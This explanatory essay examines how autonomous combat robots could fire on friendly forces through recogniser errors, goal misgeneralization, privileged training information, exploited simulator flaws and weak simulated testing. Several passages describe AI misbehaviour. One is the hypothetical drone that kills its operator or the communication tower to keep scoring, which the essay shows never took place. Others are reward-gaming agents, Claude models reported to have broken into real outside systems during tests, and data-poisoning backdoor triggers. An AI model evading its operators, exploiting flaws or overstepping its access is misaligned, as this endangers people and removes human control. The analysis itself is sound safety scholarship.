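Developers have strong reasons to correct this kind of passivity, because it lowers the win rate and makes a robot hard to demonstrate or sell. *TABX* (2026), which describes another battle simulator, found that subtracting a point for a defeat often made agents avoid combat. It counts a battle that ends with both teams in equal health as a loss, to discourage agents from only trying to survive. *Embedded Mean Field Reinforcement Learning for Perimeter-defense Game* (2025) subtracts 0.01 points for every step a defender takes and adds 10 for an interception. Neither measure accounts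 for friendly fire, but in a battle where friends could be hit, both would push the policy towards firing sooner.

Trainers can reduce passivity without lowering the penalty for hitting friends. Tomilin and colleagues let one player practise on the easier levels before level 3. It killed 15.3 enemies per game, compared with 11.5 for a player that had the same amount of training on level 3 alone, and neutral deaths stayed at about five.

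Better evidence also helps. If a robot has two recognisers with the error rates above and fires only when both flag a contact, it still fires on 90% of enemies but on only 0.25% of friends. On the supply road, 95% of the contacts flagged by both would be enemies. These figures assume that the recognisers make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely if both rely on the same muddy identification panel.

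A limit on friendly deaths can also fail, because training enforces it only for the simulator's mix of targets. In the earlier example, the robot would have met a limit of 10 friends per 1,000 contacts in the simulator, then fired on almost 48 per 1,000 on the supply road.

### Soldiers with a biased target detector

A designer can also build caution into the detector. In Canada, Reiner, Hollands and Jamieson had 28 soldiers find and identify simulated human targets by day and by night, with and without an automatic detector (*Target Detection and Identification Performance Using an Automatic Target Detection System*, 2017). According to Motherboard, the soldier stood among screens with a modified rifle, and the sight showed yellow boxes around some of the targets.

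The boxes didn't show which side a target was on, but the researchers could make the detector better at finding one side than the other. Reiner and colleagues tested three versions: one biased towards friends, one biased towards enemies, and one unbiased. Motherboard mentions only the bias towards friends.

When a detector boxes friends and enemies at different rates, whether a target has a box is a clue to its identity. If the detector boxes 90% of friends and 50% of enemies, a friend is 1.8 times as likely as an enemy to have a box, so a box suggests a friend. A missing box suggests an enemy more strongly, because the detector misses 50% of enemies but only 10% of friends. A detector biased towards friends could therefore make a soldier more suspicious of the few friends it misses.

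The detector helped soldiers find targets, especially at night, and they told friend from enemy better when a target had a box. The bias also changed how much evidence they needed before calling a boxed target hostile. They adjusted this threshold, known as beta, in the right direction but not far enough, which the researchers call a "sluggish beta" effect. Justin Hollands, one of the researchers, told Motherboard that soldiers followed the bias more when they knew about it.

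Greg Jamieson, another of the researchers, argued that such a detector doesn't have to be perfect as long as a person still pulls the trigger and understands its limits. A robot that fires by itself can adjust its threshold by exactly the right amount only if someone has given it the correct base rate and error rates.

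## How can a robot learn the wrong rule about whom to spare?

A robot can attack a friend because its recogniser labels the friend hostile. Even when the label is correct, the robot can still attack if its policy has learned a firing rule that ignores the label. The evidence for this second fault comes from video games, mazes and other simulations, not from weapons in use.

### A friendly unit retreats

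Suppose an armed robot trains in a simulator where friendly vehicles always advance beside it and enemy vehicles always drive towards it. The policy receives the recogniser's label for each vehicle, along with the vehicle's position, speed and direction. It gains points for hitting enemies and loses points for hitting friends. The rules "shoot enemies" and "shoot what approaches" then earn the same score in every simulated battle, because they differ only in situations that the simulator never produces:

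| Situation | Occurs in the simulator | "Shoot enemies" | "Shoot what approaches" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend advances beside the robot | Yes | Hold fire | Hold fire |
| Enemy approaches | Yes | Fire | Fire |
| Friend retreats towards the robot | No | Hold fire | Fire |
| Enemy drives away | No | Fire | Hold fire |

In the field, four friendly vehicles run into an ambush and drive back towards the robot. The recogniser labels all four "friendly" with 97% confidence. The robot moves behind a wall, works out the range, aims ahead of the first vehicle to allow for its speed, and hits it. The label was right, so a better camera wouldn't have helped.

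If dust had made the recogniser label the vehicles hostile, the result would have been the same, but the repair would have been different. An investigator could use the robot's log to tell the two faults apart, if the log stores the labels.

An imperfect recogniser makes a robot more likely to learn the wrong rule in training. If the labels are right 95% of the time, a policy that follows them will sometimes hit a friend. Trial and error therefore favours a policy that goes by direction, which never hits a friend in this simulator because direction always matches allegiance.

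### Goal misgeneralization

Goal misgeneralization means that a trained agent stays competent in new conditions but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave a formal definition and the first experimental demonstrations. Their definition compares two explanations of a trajectory $\tau$, the sequence of situations and actions that the agent goes through in the new conditions:

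$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R'} p(\tau \mid R')\,\eta(R') \qquad\qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first formula gives the probability of the trajectory if the agent is pursuing a goal $R'$, averaged over possible goals. The second gives its probability if the agent is a "device" $d$, a fixed set of reactions with no goal, averaged over possible devices. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each goal or device is beforehand. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns little of the reward it was trained on and $p_{\text{agt}}$ is, on average, greater than $p_{\text{dev}}$. The robot in the ambush earns very little reward, but the goal "destroy whatever approaches" explains its driving and aiming much better than a set of reactions with no goal would.

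Langosco and colleagues checked the definition on routes they had constructed through a small grid. The calculation gave a 99.99% probability that the behaviour was goal-directed for routes that led straight to where the goal used to be, and 7% for routes that mostly wandered at random. The calculation quickly becomes infeasible in larger environments, so a developer couldn't run it on a combat robot.

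A badly chosen reward lets an agent score highly while doing something the designer didn't want. Goal misgeneralization is a different problem, in which the agent scores badly once conditions change, even if the reward is exactly right.

### The CoinRun experiment

In the video game CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, avoids obstacles and enemies, and looks for a coin. The character earns points only by reaching the coin, which gives 10 points and ends the level. When Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to play the game, they always put the coin at the right-hand end, next to a wall. The agent saw only the screen image. It practised for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels with different layouts, and learned to reach the coin reliably.

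The researchers then moved the coin to random places that the agent could reach. The agent still avoided the obstacles and enemies, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The coin had some influence, because the agent missed it less often than an agent that couldn't see it would have. When 2% of the training levels had a randomly placed coin, the agent did much better in the test, and increasing that percentage improved its performance further.

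To find out what the agent was pursuing, Langosco and colleagues made the end wall passable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it went through and kept moving right, so its goal was closer to "move right" than to "go to the wall". The critic, a part of the system that estimates how many points will follow from each situation, gave its highest estimates just in front of the wall, and the presence of a coin had no discernible effect on them. A developer who inspected only the critic would have wrongly predicted that the agent would stop at the wall.

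Training on 100,000 layouts made the agent skilful, but it didn't separate "get the coin" from "move right", because moving right led to the coin in every layout. Similarly, a battle simulator with 100,000 landscapes gives a robot no practice at sparing retreating friends if friends never retreat in any of them.

An agent can learn the wrong rule even from an imperfect coincidence. In a second game, the agent was a mouse looking for cheese in a maze. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse later went to that corner wherever the cheese was. Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the cheese placed at random within an area around the corner, and these agents still relied on location unless the area was quite large. By analogy, a few simulated friends that drift slightly towards the robot might not be enough to teach it that approaching vehicles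 can be friendly.

### Which cue the agent picks up

In another maze, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow line, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. The agent chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so colour mattered more than shape. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross, then tested them with 276 pairs of objects and found that shape usually mattered more than colour. Both experiments used simple mazes but gave opposite results, so a developer can't assume that a robot will rely more on one cue than the other.

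The agents' choices weren't random, though. Brown and Young scored each object using some of an agent's choices, and these scores correctly predicted the agent's more frequent choice in 89.7% of the remaining pairs. They also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences from its training history with high accuracy.

Most of the 108 agents had trained on one object and then another. They often kept preferences from the first stage through the second, even when those preferences didn't help there. If combat robots behave the same way, a developer who adds retreating friends in a later round of training may weaken the old rule without removing it. Including retreating friends from the start would be safer.

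### Attempts at a cure

Training can settle on the wrong goal even if the simulator produces battles where the right goal calls for different actions. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, proved this for cases where such battles are rare enough. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1 and friends retreat towards the robot in one battle out of 1,000. A policy that gets all of those battles wrong, but no others, loses at most 0.001 from its average score. If training stops within 0.01 of the best possible average, it can stop at that policy.

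In their experiments, a mouse again searched mazes for cheese, or collected keys to open chests. With ordinary domain randomization, it pursued the wrong goal until the levels that separate the right goal from the wrong one made up about 10% of training in two of the games and about 1% in the third. So 2%, which was enough in CoinRun, is not always enough.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose choosing training levels by regret, which is the difference between the best possible score on a level and the score the agent actually gets:

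$$\text{regret}(\pi, \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi', \theta) - V(\pi, \theta)$$

Here $\pi$ is the policy, $\theta$ the level and $V$ the average score. A second program looks for levels with high regret and trains the robot on them. If the robot shoots retreating friends, levels that include retreating friends have high regret, so the program selects more of those levels.

In theory, a policy whose worst regret is low enough can't pursue the wrong goal on any level the simulator can produce. In practice, the method usually beat ordinary randomization but didn't always work. The most advanced version succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share of separating levels the researchers tried, down to one in 100,000. But it required the best possible score on each level, which is easy to calculate for a maze and probably impossible for a battle. When that score was estimated instead, the method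 did worse than ordinary randomization in the game with keys and chests.

The method also needs a correct reward and a simulator that can create situations where the right and wrong rules lead to different actions. If friendly vehicles have no retreat behaviour in the simulator, no search will find a battle in which they retreat. The most advanced version could handle a starting set with no levels that separate the rules, but only if it was allowed to edit levels to create some. A developer could similarly let the program reverse any unit's direction, but this would address only the mistake the developer has already thought of.

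Another approach is to make the policy readable. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) describes a policy written as a decision tree, a chain of yes-or-no questions that a person can follow. A person could see from its rules, before any test, that the agent had learned a route suited only to the training grid. When the goal or the hazards moved, the agent got stuck. That failure is closer to incompetence than to skilful pursuit of a wrong goal. A tree for a robot that handles camera images and dozens of vehicles would also be much harder to read.

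### Training with the true side

A policy can also learn the intended rule but only for situations where each object's side is known for certain. This can happen when a developer passes each object's true side from the simulator straight to the policy. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* uses the term privileged information for facts that a simulator provides but a physical robot can't measure directly.

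If the policy always receives each target's true side in training, the probability that a target is hostile is always 0 or 1. Any penalty for hitting friends then produces the same rule, which is to fire when the input is "hostile". Raising the penalty from 100 points to 10,000 doesn't change that rule, because the policy never has to decide whether to fire at a target whose side is uncertain.

In the field, a recogniser supplies the label instead. It may be only 60% confident that a vehicle is hostile, but if it passes on just the word "hostile", the policy fires as if the label were certain. Passing on the 60% doesn't fix this by itself, because a policy that has only received 0 or 1 hasn't been trained to handle 0.6.

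The same problem arises when the robot learns from a teacher. In *Learning by Cheating* (2019), the teacher is a simulated driver that knows the road layout and the position of every other road user. A student that sees only camera images then learns to copy the teacher's actions. Because the teacher has already learned to drive, the student mainly has to learn to interpret the images.

Copying fails when the teacher's decision depends on something the student can't see. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, state the condition for two situations $s_1$ and $s_2$:

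$$o(s_1) = o(s_2) \quad \text{but} \quad a(s_1) \neq a(s_2)$$

Here $o(s)$ is what the student observes in situation $s$, and $a(s)$ is the teacher's action there. The two situations look the same to the student, but the teacher acts differently in them, so the student can't match the teacher in both, however long it trains.

In the earlier example of 100 identical-looking T-72s, 70 are hostile and 30 are friendly. The teacher knows which is which, so it fires on the 70 and spares the 30. The student can't tell them apart, so the closest it can get to copying the teacher is to fire at random 70% of the time, which on average hits 49 enemies and 21 friends. With 10 points for hitting an enemy and a 100-point penalty for hitting a friend, that scores −1,610, while holding fire every time would score 0.

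Driving research shows how much this can matter. In *LEAD*, Nguyen, Fauth and colleagues (2025) point out that a teacher that knows exact speeds and positions can drive with very small safety margins, which are dangerous for a student with noisy sensors. They made the teacher ignore road users outside the student's view, slow down at night and in heavy rain, and leave more room at junctions. The student's score on long simulated routes rose from 22.5 to about 34 out of 100, although the teacher drove no better. On short routes, the student's score rose by only about one point.

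While training the teacher, Mammadov and colleagues instead restrict it to information that the student can recover from its sensors. In several simulated tasks, this made the teacher's behaviour much easier to copy. A combat teacher restricted this way couldn't tell the 100 T-72s apart either, so it would learn from the penalty to hold fire.

Air-combat research has relied on privileged information too. In August 2020, a trained program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated duels at the AlphaDogfight Trials, which the US military research agency DARPA organised. DeMay, White and colleagues acknowledge in *AlphaDogfight Trials* (2022) that the top programs had "perfect state information". The only other aircraft in each duel was the enemy.

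DARPA later moved to live flights with a modified F-16 called VISTA. Search (2025), a US Air Force test pilot, reported in *Training Environment for High Performance Aircraft Reinforcement Learning* that the program flying the aircraft still received the opponent's data directly instead of working it out from sensors. The flights were useful tests of manoeuvring, but they did not test whether the program could tell friend from enemy. Search also reported that a follow-up programme, VENOM, was to use data from the aircraft's own sensors.

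### Exploiting flaws in the simulator

A policy can also score well by using something possible only in the simulator. OpenAI's *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), for example, describes simulated agents that played hide-and-seek in an area with movable boxes and ramps. After many millions of games, the seekers learned to climb a ramp onto a box and "surf" the box to the hiders' shelter, which helped them win even though surfing itself wasn't rewarded. The simulator let agents push themselves along even when they weren't touching the ground, so a seeker could hold on to the box beneath it and move the box too.

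Suppose a combat simulator saves computing time by letting a robot's shells pass through friendly vehicles without damaging them. A policy trained in it can learn to take cover behind a friendly vehicle and fire through it. In the field, the first shot would hit that vehicle, even if the robot had identified everyone correctly.

Making a simulator more accurate doesn't reliably prevent such failures. In *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots*, Singh (2026) studied simulators that use neural networks to predict how a four-legged robot will move. Singh further trained 18 copies of a published simulator on new data. All 18 made better short-term predictions than the original, but policies trained in 13 of them failed in a separate physics program. Exploitation may not explain every failure, but the result shows that a simulator's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether policies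 trained in it will work elsewhere.

### The drone that "killed its operator"

In May 2023, Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a story at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. In the society's original summary, a simulated drone had to destroy anti-aircraft missile sites, and a human operator had the final say on each strike. The drone earned points for destroying sites, so it killed the operator, who sometimes told it not to attack. After it learned in training that killing the operator would lose it points, it destroyed the communication tower instead.

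No such simulation took place. Navy Times reports that an Air Force spokesperson denied on June 2 that the Air Force had run one. It also quotes Hamilton as saying, "We've never run that experiment", and reports his view that the Air Force wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) reports that Hamilton said he "mis-spoke" and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The thought experiment's exact origin is unknown.

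The story illustrates a badly chosen reward, which leaves out something the designer cares about. It doesn't illustrate mistaken identity, because the imaginary drone correctly identifies whom it is attacking, or goal misgeneralization, because the drone is collecting the points its designers offered. Nobody ran the experiment, so the story is not evidence of how often a trained drone would behave like this.

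The plot also depends on a strange design that lets the drone fire unless the operator objects. If each strike needed new approval from the operator, the drone couldn't score after killing the operator or destroying the tower. A separate program that blocked the weapon until approval arrived would remove the incentive to do either, as long as the drone couldn't bypass it.

### Would firing limits prevent this?

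A sceptic can object that a weapon differs from a video game. Langosco and colleagues deliberately put the coin in the same place every time, and their agent learned as a single system to turn screen images into movements. Weapon developers can divide the work among separate programs and write the firing rules by hand. Even the program that won the AlphaDogfight Trials didn't learn when to fire. Aviation Week's *DARPA* explains that the program did damage just by keeping its opponent inside a narrow cone in front of its aircraft.

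This objection is partly right. A hand-written rule that blocks fire on anything labelled "friendly" would have saved the four retreating vehicles, whatever goal the policy had learned. The experiments show that a skilful agent can pursue the wrong goal, but they don't show how likely a particular weapon is to do so.

Hard limits work best on things the robot can measure. In the AlphaDogfight duels, both aircraft routinely broke the training rule against passing within 500 feet of each other. The simulator didn't enforce this rule, though a few lines of code could have done so because the exact distance was available. Similarly, a robot that can measure its own position can be programmed not to fire outside a permitted area.

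Limits on a policy's actions can also keep it away from the parts of a simulator that are wrong. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a policy for a robotic fish that, when given direct control of the motor in simulation, commanded oscillations too fast for the real motor. The researchers restricted the policy to a few settings of a swimming motion, and it then worked on the real fish. They never tried the unrestricted policy on the fish, so it isn't certain that the restriction is why the policy worked.

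It is much harder to base such a limit on allegiance, because the robot can't measure it. A rule against firing on "friendly" vehicles fails if dust makes the recogniser label them hostile. A rule against firing near reported friendly positions fails if the retreating unit has lost its radio. A ban on firing at anything within a certain area would protect the unit without identifying it, but it would also protect any enemy who followed the unit in.

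## Why can a robot pass simulated tests and still fail in the field?

A developer will probably test a combat robot in thousands of simulated battles before an army deploys it. Suppose the robot has learned to shoot whatever approaches. If friendly vehicles never retreat in the simulated battles, the robot will pass, but it may still fire on the first friendly crew that retreats toward it. The evidence on why tests miss such faults comes from laboratory robots, image and speech recognition, robotaxis and calculations with made-up numbers, not from tests of combat robots.

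### Training and testing in the same simulator

Developers normally hold some scenes back from training and use them for the test. This catches a recogniser that has only memorised its training pictures, but not one that relies on a false cue the simulator puts into every scene, because the test scenes contain the cue too.

Such a test can even favour the worse of two recognisers. For example, the earlier simulator puts friends on roads and enemies in woodland. Recogniser A relies on the background and labels 99.9% of the test vehicles correctly. Recogniser B relies on the vehicle itself and gets 98% right, because some vehicles are small and blurred. The developer picks A for its higher score. In the field, half of the friendly vehicles are hiding under trees, and A labels almost all of those hostile. That is about half of all friendly vehicles, whereas B would have mislabelled about 2%.

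In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) measured how well success in a simulator predicts success on a real robot. They scanned a room with cardboard obstacles, rebuilt it in the Habitat simulator, and had nine navigation programs drive the same routes in both the real room and the simulated one. With the simulator settings from a public competition, eight of the nine programs reached the goal almost every time in simulation, but success rates on the real robot varied widely. The correlation between simulated and real success was only 0.18, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

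Much of the problem came from how the simulator handled collisions. When a simulated robot hit an obstacle, it slid along the surface, while the real robot stopped. Programs trained with sliding learned to use it to cut corners, and the simulated test counted these shortcuts as successes because it allowed sliding too. After Kadian and colleagues turned sliding off in the test, the correlation between simulated and real results rose to 0.844. But they had chosen the settings that best matched these nine programs' real results, so the corrected simulator might predict other programs' results less well. They also found the flaw only after comparing the simulator with a real robot.

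More recent simulators can have the same weakness. *PRM-as-a-Judge 1.5* (2026) compares nine robot-control models in simulation and on real hardware, on tasks such as hanging up mugs and inserting tubes. All nine did worse on real hardware. The correlation between their simulated and real rankings ranged from 0.18 to 0.58, depending on the measure.

Testing in a second simulator from another company would catch some of these errors, but not those that both simulators share. The two radar simulators described earlier used the same 3D models, so a model with the wrong number of road wheels would be wrong in both.

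Software that reasons about its situation can also mistake the real world for a simulation. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude models that broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real.

### Equal scores, different rules

A recogniser can learn an unreliable rule even if the developer corrects every false cue in the simulator. In the earlier example, counting road wheels and looking for identification panels worked equally well until mud hid the panels. Nothing in the training or the test determines which of these rules the recogniser learns.

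A training process can produce many models that score equally well on the test but behave differently elsewhere, a problem researchers call underspecification. Which model the developer gets can depend on chance, because training usually starts from random numbers and goes through the examples in random order. A number called the seed fixes both.

D'Amour, Heller and colleagues carried out the best-known experiments in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained 50 copies of an image-recognition network on the same photographs, changing only the random seed. On ordinary test photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, they averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A copy's score on the ordinary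 photographs barely helped predict its score on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten copies of a program that detects diabetic eye disease, then tested them on pictures from a type of camera missing from the training data. Performance varied more between copies on the new camera than on the standard test. Two copies had almost identical calibration (agreement between stated confidence and how often a system is right) on the four familiar camera types, but clearly different calibration on the new one. Similarly, if an army fits its robots with a new thermal sight, it might not know whether their confidence scores are still as reliable as they were with the old one.

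Newer and larger models can still perform almost identically on familiar data and very differently on unfamiliar data. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, trained a speech recogniser six times with different seeds. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on new recordings of the kind used in training, but by 8.57 points on a collection of different recordings. A developer who chose the version with the best score on the familiar kind of recording would have picked the one that did worst on the other collection.

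The versions' error rates also differed widely within groups of speakers. For Black speakers, who had the highest error rate, the six versions differed by 4.68 points, 2.7 times the width of the margin of error from testing one version. Larger and more varied training sets generally reduced the seed's effect on differences between groups, but didn't remove it. A recogniser's error rate on one ally's vehicles could likewise depend on chance, even if its overall score hardly changed from one training run to the next.

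*Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority* (2025) argues that, because results vary between seeds, more evidence is needed to claim that one medical imaging model is better than another.

Sometimes the training data favour the wrong rule, so every copy of a recogniser learns it. D'Amour and colleagues distinguish this from underspecification, where the rule a copy learns depends on chance. The radar networks that Shaya tested on new scenes look more like examples of the first problem, because their accuracy there was about equally low with three different seeds (the standard deviation was only 0.8 points). A developer who trained 50 recognisers in the road-and-woodland simulator would probably get 50 that relied on woodland, and picking the best of them would hardly help.

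### Familiar and unfamiliar encounters

A simulated test measures errors in situations that the simulator can produce. The field error rate also depends on the remaining situations, such as a friendly tank with a home-made cage or a road full of refugees. If $u$ is the share of encounters that are unfamiliar, then

$$e_{\text{field}} = (1-u)\,e_{\text{familiar}} + u\,e_{\text{unfamiliar}}$$

Suppose the robot mislabels 0.1% of objects in familiar situations and 30% in unfamiliar ones, and 2% of its encounters are unfamiliar. The field error rate is

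$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times 30\% \approx 0.7\%$$

The error rate in the field is 0.7%, seven times the 0.1% measured in simulation. About 86% of the errors come from the 2% of encounters that were missing from the test.

Further work on familiar situations would therefore achieve little, because eliminating every error that the simulator can reveal would only cut the field error rate from 0.7% to 0.6%. Halving the error rate in unfamiliar situations would cut the field error rate to 0.4%, but the developer can't measure errors in situations that the simulator doesn't contain.

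The share of unfamiliar encounters can also change during a war, even if the robot doesn't. If a new ally brings vehicles that the simulator lacks and 10% of encounters become unfamiliar, the error rate in the field rises to 3.1%, while the error rate in simulation stays at 0.1%.

### How many clean trials are enough?

Even a perfectly realistic test needs a great many trials to show that an error is rare. Suppose an army demands fewer than 1 false hostile in 10,000 friendly encounters. If the robot's true error rate is $p$, its chance of getting through $n$ independent encounters without an error is $(1-p)^n$. For 95% confidence, a robot that only just misses the standard should have no more than a 5% chance of passing:

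$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)} \approx \frac{3}{p}$$

With $p$ at 1 in 10,000, the army needs about 30,000 friendly encounters without a single false hostile.

By the same formula, if a robot makes no errors in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its error rate is about $3/n$. After 100 trials without an error, it could still be mislabelling 3% of friends. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this rule to surgeons when some were reporting series of operations without a death or complication.

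The army needs about 47,000 trials in total to support the same claim if the robot makes one error, and about 63,000 if it makes two. Even a robot with a true error rate of 1 in 30,000, a third of the maximum allowed, has only a 37% chance of completing 30,000 encounters without an error.

Only encounters with friends count towards the 30,000, so a test where 80% of contacts are hostile requires 150,000 contacts. If an army staged 100 friendly encounters a day with real vehicles, the test would take 300 days.

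Self-driving cars present the same difficulty on a larger scale. *Driving to Safety*, a report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, uses the American rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark. To show with 95% confidence that its cars were at least that safe, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. The same fleet would need about 400 years to estimate a death rate of that size to within 20%.

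### A million runs in one simulator

A simulator can produce 30,000 friendly encounters in very little time, but if the whole test is run there, the limit of $3/n$ applies only to the simulator's own mix of situations.

Suppose the robot makes no errors in familiar situations, and so makes none in a million simulated encounters with friends. The upper limit on its error rate would then be 3 in a million. Suppose also that 2% of encounters in the field are unfamiliar and the robot gets 30% of those wrong. It would make 6,000 errors in a million encounters, which is 60 times what the army allows. If the army tested the robot on 500 friendly encounters drawn at random from the field, it would have a 95% chance of seeing at least one error.

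Running more simulated tests reduces random variation in the results but not the simulator's own error, because every run uses the same 3D models, sensor formulas and assumptions about how friends behave. Similarly, if a scale reads two kilograms too low, weighing a sack a thousand times gives a precise average that is still two kilograms too low.

Real data can also be less independent than they seem. Shaya warns that radar images of the same vehicle from neighbouring directions are nearly duplicates, so a random split puts almost the same picture in both the training set and the test set. Thirty thousand photographs of ten friendly tanks on one training ground, or 30,000 encounters with one battalion during a dry week in June, would not be 30,000 independent trials.

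Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, propose a way to combine the two kinds of test. They run some trials twice, once on the real robot and once in a simulated copy of the same scene, and use the differences to correct a much larger set of simulated trials. In one version of the method, the estimated success rate is

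$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(Y_i - f_i\right)$$

The first term is the average result of $N$ simulated trials. The second is the average difference between the real result $Y_i$ and the simulated result $f_i$ in $n$ paired trials. For example, a robot might succeed in 95% of 10,000 simulated trials. If it succeeds in 94 of the 100 paired trials in simulation but only 80 in reality, the correction is −14 percentage points and the estimated real success rate is 81%.

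Increasing $N$ makes only the first term more precise. The uncertainty in the second depends on the number of real trials and on how well each simulated result predicts the paired real result. With robot arms handling objects, Badithela and colleagues needed 20% to 25% fewer real trials than they otherwise would have. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) notes in an overview of robot testing that the extra simulated trials added no precision in a setting where the simulator predicted real results poorly.

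A saving of a quarter is useful, but far from enough to replace real tests. It also comes from experiments that measured average success rather than very rare errors. If the robot makes an error in 1 of every 10,000 trials, there is a 97% chance that 300 paired trials will include no errors in the real tests, so the correction would reveal almost nothing about how often the robot mistakes a friend for an enemy.

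### After a software update

Suppose an army completes its 30,000 clean field trials, and a month later the developer retrains the recogniser to include a new enemy vehicle. The trials tested the old version, and the new one may have learned a different rule for vehicles unrelated to the update.

The speech experiment by Ginjala and colleagues resembles such an update. The researchers trained all six versions from the same released model on the same additional recordings. The seed could affect only the order of the recordings and which parts of the network were randomly switched off during training. When the researchers stopped switching parts off, most of the variation in their main measure remained. Retraining on the same data in a different order may therefore change how a model behaves on unfamiliar data, and an update that adds new data could change it more.

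Old trial results can still be useful after an update. If the developer changes only the map display, the trials still apply to the recogniser and policy. If the developer retrains the recogniser, a tester can run the new version on recordings from the old trials and look for changed labels, which is much cheaper than staging the encounters again. But if a new policy moves the robot to a different position, the old recordings no longer show what its cameras would see.

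An army that updated its robots every month and wanted the same assurance each time would need about 1,000 new friendly encounters a day. It would probably rely on simulated tests for most updates instead. That would be like comparing the six versions in the speech experiment only on the familiar recordings, where they were almost indistinguishable.

### One model in a thousand robots

An error that is rare for one robot can be common for an army. If 1,000 robots each meet 10 friends a day and mislabel 1 friend in 10,000, the expected number of false hostiles is

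$$1{,}000 \times 10 \times \frac{1}{10{,}000} = 1 \text{ per day}$$

Over a 90-day campaign, the fleet would mistake friends for enemies 90 times, though not every mistake would lead to a shot. In three days, it would meet as many friends as the army used in its entire 30,000-trial test.

An average of one error a day doesn't show how the errors are spread over time. If they were independent, ten or more on the same day would happen about once in 25,000 years. But robots with the same model tend to make the same mistake when they see the same thing. Suppose an allied brigade puts up a new kind of camouflage net, and 100 robots each mislabel one of its vehicles that afternoon. If this happens once every 100 days and there are no other errors, the average is still one a day.

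Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, warns of "mass fratricide", in which many weapons of the same type attack friendly forces at once. The damage depends partly on how much time passes before a person can intervene. A weapon that needs approval for each attack can be stopped after the first mistake. In the worst case, a fully autonomous weapon could keep attacking the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition, while others with the same fault do so elsewhere.

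When machines share software, one fault can affect all of them at once, as has already happened with crewed aircraft. In February 2007, six American F-22 fighters lost their navigation, their fuel systems and part of their communications as they crossed the international date line, according to *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?* (Wood, 2023). Part of the code apparently couldn't handle the change of date. The pilots got home safely, but no F-22 could serve as a backup for another because they all had the same fault.

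Robotaxi fleets have had similar problems. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car drove into a flooded section of a road with a 40-mile-per-hour speed limit. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles, and regulators estimated that all of them had the fault, according to Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* (2026). In June, Waymo recalled almost 4,000 vehicles because their software could fail to recognise closed construction zones on freeways, and all of them had that fault, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026). These accounts don't make clear how Waymo had tested the software.

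Shared software also makes repairs faster. Waymo introduced new restrictions and gave every affected car an interim update on the day of the flood incident. An army could do the same for robots within radio contact, but a jammed robot would keep the fault until someone recovered it.

Asking a person for help can also fail when many robots do it at once. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals, but some asked for human confirmation first. Waymo's *autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that a spike in these requests created a backlog, and some of the waiting cars added to the congestion. If a dust storm made 1,000 combat robots unsure about nearby vehicles, their operators could face a similar backlog during an attack.

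An army could give its robots several different models so that fewer of them make the same mistake at once. D'Amour and colleagues found that even copies of a model trained with different random seeds often disagree. On average, two of their 50 networks gave different answers for 16% of ordinary test photographs and 51% of photographs from a harder collection. But if all the models were trained in the road-and-woodland simulator, most of them would still mistake a friend under trees for an enemy.

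### Hidden triggers

An opponent can also plant a fault through data poisoning, which means adding or altering training examples so that the model learns a hidden rule. The poisoned examples might teach a recogniser to label as hostile any vehicle that carries a certain symbol, called the trigger. The recogniser works normally on vehicles without the symbol, so it can get an excellent test score if none of the test vehicles carry it.

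A test will miss this fault unless it includes the trigger, and the tester usually doesn't know what the trigger is. Realistic trials don't solve the problem, because if nobody has yet used the symbol in the field, 30,000 encounters drawn from field conditions will all lack it. The $3/n$ rule holds only if future encounters resemble those in the test, but an opponent can hide the trigger for months and then, on the day of an attack, paint it on captured vehicles or on walls beside a friendly convoy's route.

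Training in simulation gives some protection, because developers who generate their own images know where the labels came from. But they often get 3D models, surface textures or a trained network from someone else, and any of these could introduce a hidden fault into the recogniser.

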